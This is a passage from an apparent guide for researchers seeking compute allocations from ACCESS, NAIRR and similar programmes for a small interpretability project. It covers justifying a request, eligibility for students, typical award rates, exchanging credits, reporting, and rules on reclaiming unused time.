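ACCESS says it can reject a Maximize request that doesn't describe the applicant's access to other computers or doesn't include performance data. It says most reductions and refusals happen because applicants don't adequately justify the amount of computing they request.

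The question about other computers can be hard to answer for a small project. At NJIT, the project's 570 GPU-hours would use about 7% of a principal investigator's free yearly allowance, so an applicant there would struggle to explain why the university's cluster isn't enough. A researcher at Manitoba could say that none of the general GPU nodes on the cluster there has enough memory for the model.

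Common problems in NAIRR requests include ignoring the required outline, putting references in the main document, and giving no evidence that the team has worked at a similar scale. Reviewers also consider whether the team is ready to start and likely to make early progress, and Michael and Middelkoop advise submitting only when the team could use the machine immediately.

### What a student without a grant can do

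Graduate students at US universities can lead an Explore or Discover project on ACCESS, with or without a grant. They need a signed letter from their advisor on university letterhead, confirming that the advisor knows about the request and will guide the computing. Undergraduates can join a project but not lead one.

ACCESS allows researchers without funding only one allocation, so a student should put the patching and steering experiments in the same request. The award lasts 12 months, and the student can ask for 12-month extensions up to a total of five years, within the same credit limit. Researchers with no institution can't use ACCESS, even as members of someone else's project.

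A student's first useful step is probably to benchmark the code on the university's cluster. This requires few resources, and the timings support an application to either programme.

### How much of a request programmes grant

In its yearly competition for 2025, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada awarded 84% of the CPU time that applicants requested, compared with the 31% mentioned earlier for GPU time. These percentages measure the time awarded, not how many of the 702 applications succeeded. The Alliance has since published a report on the 2026 round, which the University of Alberta's *RAC Annual Reports* links to.

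Tripling a request to offset an expected cut is risky, because technical staff check whether the amount is reasonable and look for differences between the online form and the written description. The size of a GPU award also depends on evidence of previous GPU use and on the size of the group. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide* strongly encourages first-time applicants to discuss a draft with the Alliance before submitting.

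A better response is to decide in advance what to drop. If a programme cut the example request to 31%, the project would have 177 GPU-hours. Patching each head at all positions together, in both directions, takes 16 GPU-hours, and steering takes 30. Tripling both to allow for reruns brings the total to 138 GPU-hours, which leaves 39 for testing separate positions for the most important heads.

In January 2025, ACCESS reported a much higher figure for Maximize, its largest tier. The 90 projects in the previous round received an average of 90% of what they requested. This figure combines different kinds of resources and doesn't show how many applicants ACCESS turned down, so it is a poor guide to the chances of getting scarce GPUs. NAIRR applicants can look at the programme's list of previous awards to see what similar projects received.

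### Turning an award into running jobs

ACCESS awards credits, which the researcher exchanges for time on a particular machine. The limits are 400,000 credits for Explore, 1.5 million for Discover and 3 million for Accelerate. One credit is worth roughly an hour on one processor core, and a GPU-hour requires more. According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, researchers get half their credits at the start and the other half after a progress report.

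The first half of an Explore project's award is 200,000 credits, which covers 570 GPU-hours if each uses no more than about 350 credits. At a higher rate, the researcher would need to schedule the progress report before the GPU time runs out.

The organisation that runs the machine can approve, change or refuse an exchange, so each one needs a brief justification. Zwicky Transient Facility's *ACCESS allocation management* includes one from an astronomy project that asked for 5,000 GPU-hours to process about 56 million records of how stars' brightness changes. At 0.25 seconds per record, this comes to about 3,900 GPU-hours, and the project explained that some batches used more hours because they needed extra memory. According to the same guide, ACCESS prefers not to allocate very large amounts of one resource at once.

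The first jobs on a new machine should check that the code still works. The researcher can repeat a few patches from the old machine and compare the logit differences. Tiny discrepancies are normal with 16-bit numbers, but a change in the ranking of the strongest heads would need investigation. The researcher can then rerun the speed benchmark to check whether the award will cover the planned experiments.

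If the queue is too long, the researcher can ask to move unused time to another machine. ACCESS's *How-To* describes this as an exchange between resources, which also needs approval.

### Reporting, publication and unused time

NAIRR projects send updates of two or three paragraphs after one month and six months, then a three-page final report, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. An ACCESS progress report can be up to three pages. Logging the GPU-hours for each experiment from the first day helps with reporting to both programmes.

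ACCESS and NAIRR both expect researchers to publish their results. When either programme makes an award, it publishes the project's title and abstract with the lead researcher's name, so a group planning to submit a paper for anonymous review may want to keep the abstract general. ACCESS keeps the rest of a request confidential, but staff from several organisations may read a NAIRR proposal, so applicants shouldn't put proprietary information in it.

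The example project needs about 12 days on two GPUs, so a researcher is more likely to lose time by starting late than by working slowly. ACCESS projects lose any unused balance when the award ends and can request an extension only during the last 90 days. If a project requests one, the organisation running the machine may reduce a large remaining balance.

Some centres take time back earlier. Under NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, projects that underuse their time in the first three quarters of the year lose some of it to other projects, on a schedule that changes yearly. At Argonne, ALCF's *Pullback Policy* covers projects in the INCITE and ALCC programmes. If an INCITE project has used less than 15% of its award by 1 May, the centre can remove up to 15% of the unused balance after discussing it with the researchers.

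LUMI (2026) has a stricter rule for non-industrial Regular and Extreme Scale awards. After six months, it cuts the total award to 60% unless the project has used more than 40%. A project that has used 40,000 of its 100,000 GPU-hours would have its total cut to 60,000, leaving 20,000, while one that has used 41,000 would keep its remaining 59,000. A group that expects to fall just short of the threshold can avoid the cut by bringing some planned runs forward.

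Researchers also need to copy their files before access ends. DeltaAI users have 30 days after a project expires to manage their data, but they can't run jobs during that time, according to NCSA's *Account Administration*. The example project's scores and responses take up less than 1 GB, and the researcher can download the model weights again.
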